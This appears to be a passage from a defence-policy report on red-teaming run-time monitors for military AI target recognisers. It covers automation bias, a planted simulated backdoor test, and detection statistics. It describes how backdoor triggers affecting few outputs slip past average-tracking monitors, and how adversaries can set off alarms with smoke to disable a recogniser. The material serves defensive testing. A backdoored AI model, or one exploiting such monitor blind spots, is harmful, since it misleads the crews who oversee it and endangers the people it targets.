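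The US Army's use of the Patriot air-defence system in Iraq in 2003 showed the danger of over-reliance on automation. Two of its 11 launches shot down allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war, compared with nine missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low error rate would produce several false targets. The Army psychologist Hawley (2017), who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

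Crews can also be wrong to reject a machine's answer. In 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it and shot the aircraft down. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case to show that distrusting a machine can be as deadly as trusting it. A monitor that makes operators doubt a reliable recogniser could therefore also cause deaths.

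In one experiment, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This is encouraging, but the experiment was a voluntary survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets answering questions at their own pace are a poor guide to how a tired crew would behave in combat.

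Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. This makes backdoors harder to defend against, because operators come to trust a backdoored model while it performs well, before its trigger appears.

### Finding 5-3

None of this evidence involves an enemy who chooses the machine's errors. In Finding 5-3, the National Academies committee concluded that the effect of adversarial attacks on systems that combine people and AI "has not been well understood". Its Recommendation 5-1 calls for research into ways to keep a system working under attack, including direct human intervention. That research is reasonable, but a department can't yet count on a human operator as a proven safeguard.

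A red team could start to fill the gap with a fairly small experiment. Some crews would face an attack with the monitor on, and others would face the same attack with it off. The difference in their results would show how much the alarm helps. A third group would get a false alarm and no attack, and a fourth would get neither. Comparing those two groups would show how much a false alarm harms performance. Crews should take part in several sessions, because their response to the twentieth alarm may differ greatly from their response to the first.

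### Alarms the enemy sets off

An adversary who can't fool the recogniser might still be able to trigger its monitor. Smoke, or large sheets printed with odd patterns, could make the images look unfamiliar enough to raise an alarm. If the alarm automatically switches the recogniser off, the adversary has disabled it without knowing anything about the model. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance can enlarge a system's attack surface, and this attack may be an example.

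How much the enemy gains depends on when the system switches back. A latched system keeps the fallback in control until it meets a separate release condition, while an unlatched one returns control as soon as the alarm condition ends. If five minutes of smoke put a latched system into fallback for an hour, five minutes of smoke every hour would keep the recogniser off all day. In an unlatched system, the same smoke would keep it off for only two hours a day. But an unlatched system would also return control to a backdoored model as soon as the backdoor's trigger left the camera's view.

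An attacker gains less from provoking alarms if the automatic response is milder. For example, the recogniser's labels could stay on the map in a different colour while analysts check them, and only a person could switch the recogniser off. Requiring a second sign of trouble, such as disagreement with the radar, would also make false alarms harder to provoke, though it would delay the response to real attacks. The red team can measure the problem by trying to trigger the monitor with as little effort as possible and recording how many hours of use the unit loses for each hour of the team's work. Repeated false alarms could also do lasting damage by teaching operators to dismiss the alarm before a real attack.

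### The simulated-backdoor test

The National Academies committee gave only a one-sentence outline of its proposal to test the monitor with a simulated backdoor. A working version for the target recogniser might go like this:

1. The red team plants a harmless backdoor in a copy of the recogniser and confirms that the copy otherwise performs like the original.
2. The owner fixes the monitor's thresholds and writes down how soon an alarm must come to be useful.
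3. A crew uses the copy for a long period without any trigger, so that testers can count false alarms.
4. The red team introduces the trigger at times the crew doesn't know, in some sessions but not in others.
5. The crew responds as it would on a mission, and testers follow events until the recogniser is back in use or the mission ends.

Whether a monitor passes the test depends largely on how many outputs the trigger affects. If the trigger makes the model mislabel every vehicle, almost any monitor will pass. If it affects only two outputs in 1,000, as in the earlier example, a monitor that tracks averages will probably miss it. Testers should therefore vary how often the trigger appears, for example on every launcher, then one in five, then one in 50, and report the frequency at which the monitor stops detecting the attack.

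An easier method is to leave the model unchanged and have a program swap some of its output labels. This is good enough to test how a crew reacts or whether fixed limits on outputs work. It isn't a fair test of a monitor that uses confidence scores, because the swapped labels would keep the scores of the original answers, whereas a model with a real backdoor produces its own scores for the wrong answers.

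Testers also need access to the system's records. At a 2022 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), Chad Bieber of the Pentagon's AI office warned that engineers can't add measuring instruments to AI software afterwards, because this might change how it runs. His colleague Jane Pinelis described a test of resilience that covers diagnosing an attack and recovering from it, so the test would have to continue after the alarm sounds.

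### Four things to record

| Measure | Definition | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | Share of attacks that raise an alarm before the deadline | Counting alarms that came too late to help |
| Delay | Time from the first wrong output to the alarm | Leaving missed attacks out, which makes the monitor look faster |
| False-alarm rate | Share of windows without an attack that raise an alarm | Measuring it only in good weather |
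| Mission outcome | Whether the unit achieved its aim after the response | Scoring the monitor and ignoring the crew |

The mission determines the deadline. If an enemy needs 10 minutes to move a launcher across open ground, an alarm after 12 minutes counts as a miss.

Mission outcome needs its own measurement because the response can fail at each stage. Suppose the monitor detects 90 per cent of attacks in time, the operator responds correctly to 80 per cent of those alarms, and the fallback then works 85 per cent of the time. The response succeeds in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 61 per cent of attacks. Raising detection to 99 per cent would increase this to 67 per cent, while training operators to respond correctly to 95 per cent of alarms would increase it to 73 per cent. An owner who recorded only the detection probability would probably spend the money on the monitor.

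### What 60 clean trials prove

Suppose the red team attacks 60 times and the monitor detects every attack. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of that result is:

P(no misses) = (1 − p)^60

With p at 5 per cent, this is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent, so a monitor that bad would have been unlikely to pass the test. The probability is 5 per cent when p is 4.9 per cent, so testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent, but not that it is zero.

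| Attacks, all detected | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single miss in 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a miss, which few units could afford to fly. Testers could replay recorded video to the monitor for most of these trials and save live flights for testing crews and fallbacks.

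The limit applies only to attacks like those the red team tried, in the same proportions. If the 60 trials consisted of 20 with a painted square, 20 with a net and 20 with a decoy, the limit for each kind is 13.9 per cent. An enemy who learns which kind the monitor handles worst will use that kind every time. The trials set no limit for kinds of attack that nobody tried.

Sixty passes over the same launcher on one sunny afternoon might amount to only a few independent trials, so the red team should spread the passes over different days, places, heights and crews.

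### From a finding to a fix

The right fix depends on which step in the chain failed. If the monitor missed a trigger that affected only launchers, engineers could score launchers separately. If the alarm sounded and the crew dismissed it, a clearer message or more training may help, but a more sensitive monitor would probably make things worse. If the fallback failed, the owner needs a better one or a plan for working without it.

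Changing a threshold is quick, but it trades missed failures against false alarms. The red team has to measure both again after the change, preferably with attacks that the engineers didn't use to choose the new threshold. Otherwise the test may show only that the engineers have fitted the monitor to a few known cases.

Each successful attack should also become a regression test, saved with its images, the model version, the monitor's settings and the expected response. Engineers need to rerun the test after every update. Speakers told the National Academies committee that each update could change a model's performance significantly.

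Rerunning saved attacks isn't enough after an update, because the red team designed them for the old model. An adversarial patch may stop working only because retraining shifted the model's weights, and an attacker who optimised a new patch might succeed within an hour. So the red team has to design new attacks against the updated model and plant its simulated backdoor again in a copy of it.

Auto GCAS needs much less of this when the controller it supervises changes, because its check depends on the aircraft and the terrain. A recogniser's monitor often depends on the recogniser, so when the recogniser changes, engineers have to recalibrate the monitor before the red team returns, and the crew needs to know that an alarm may now mean something different.
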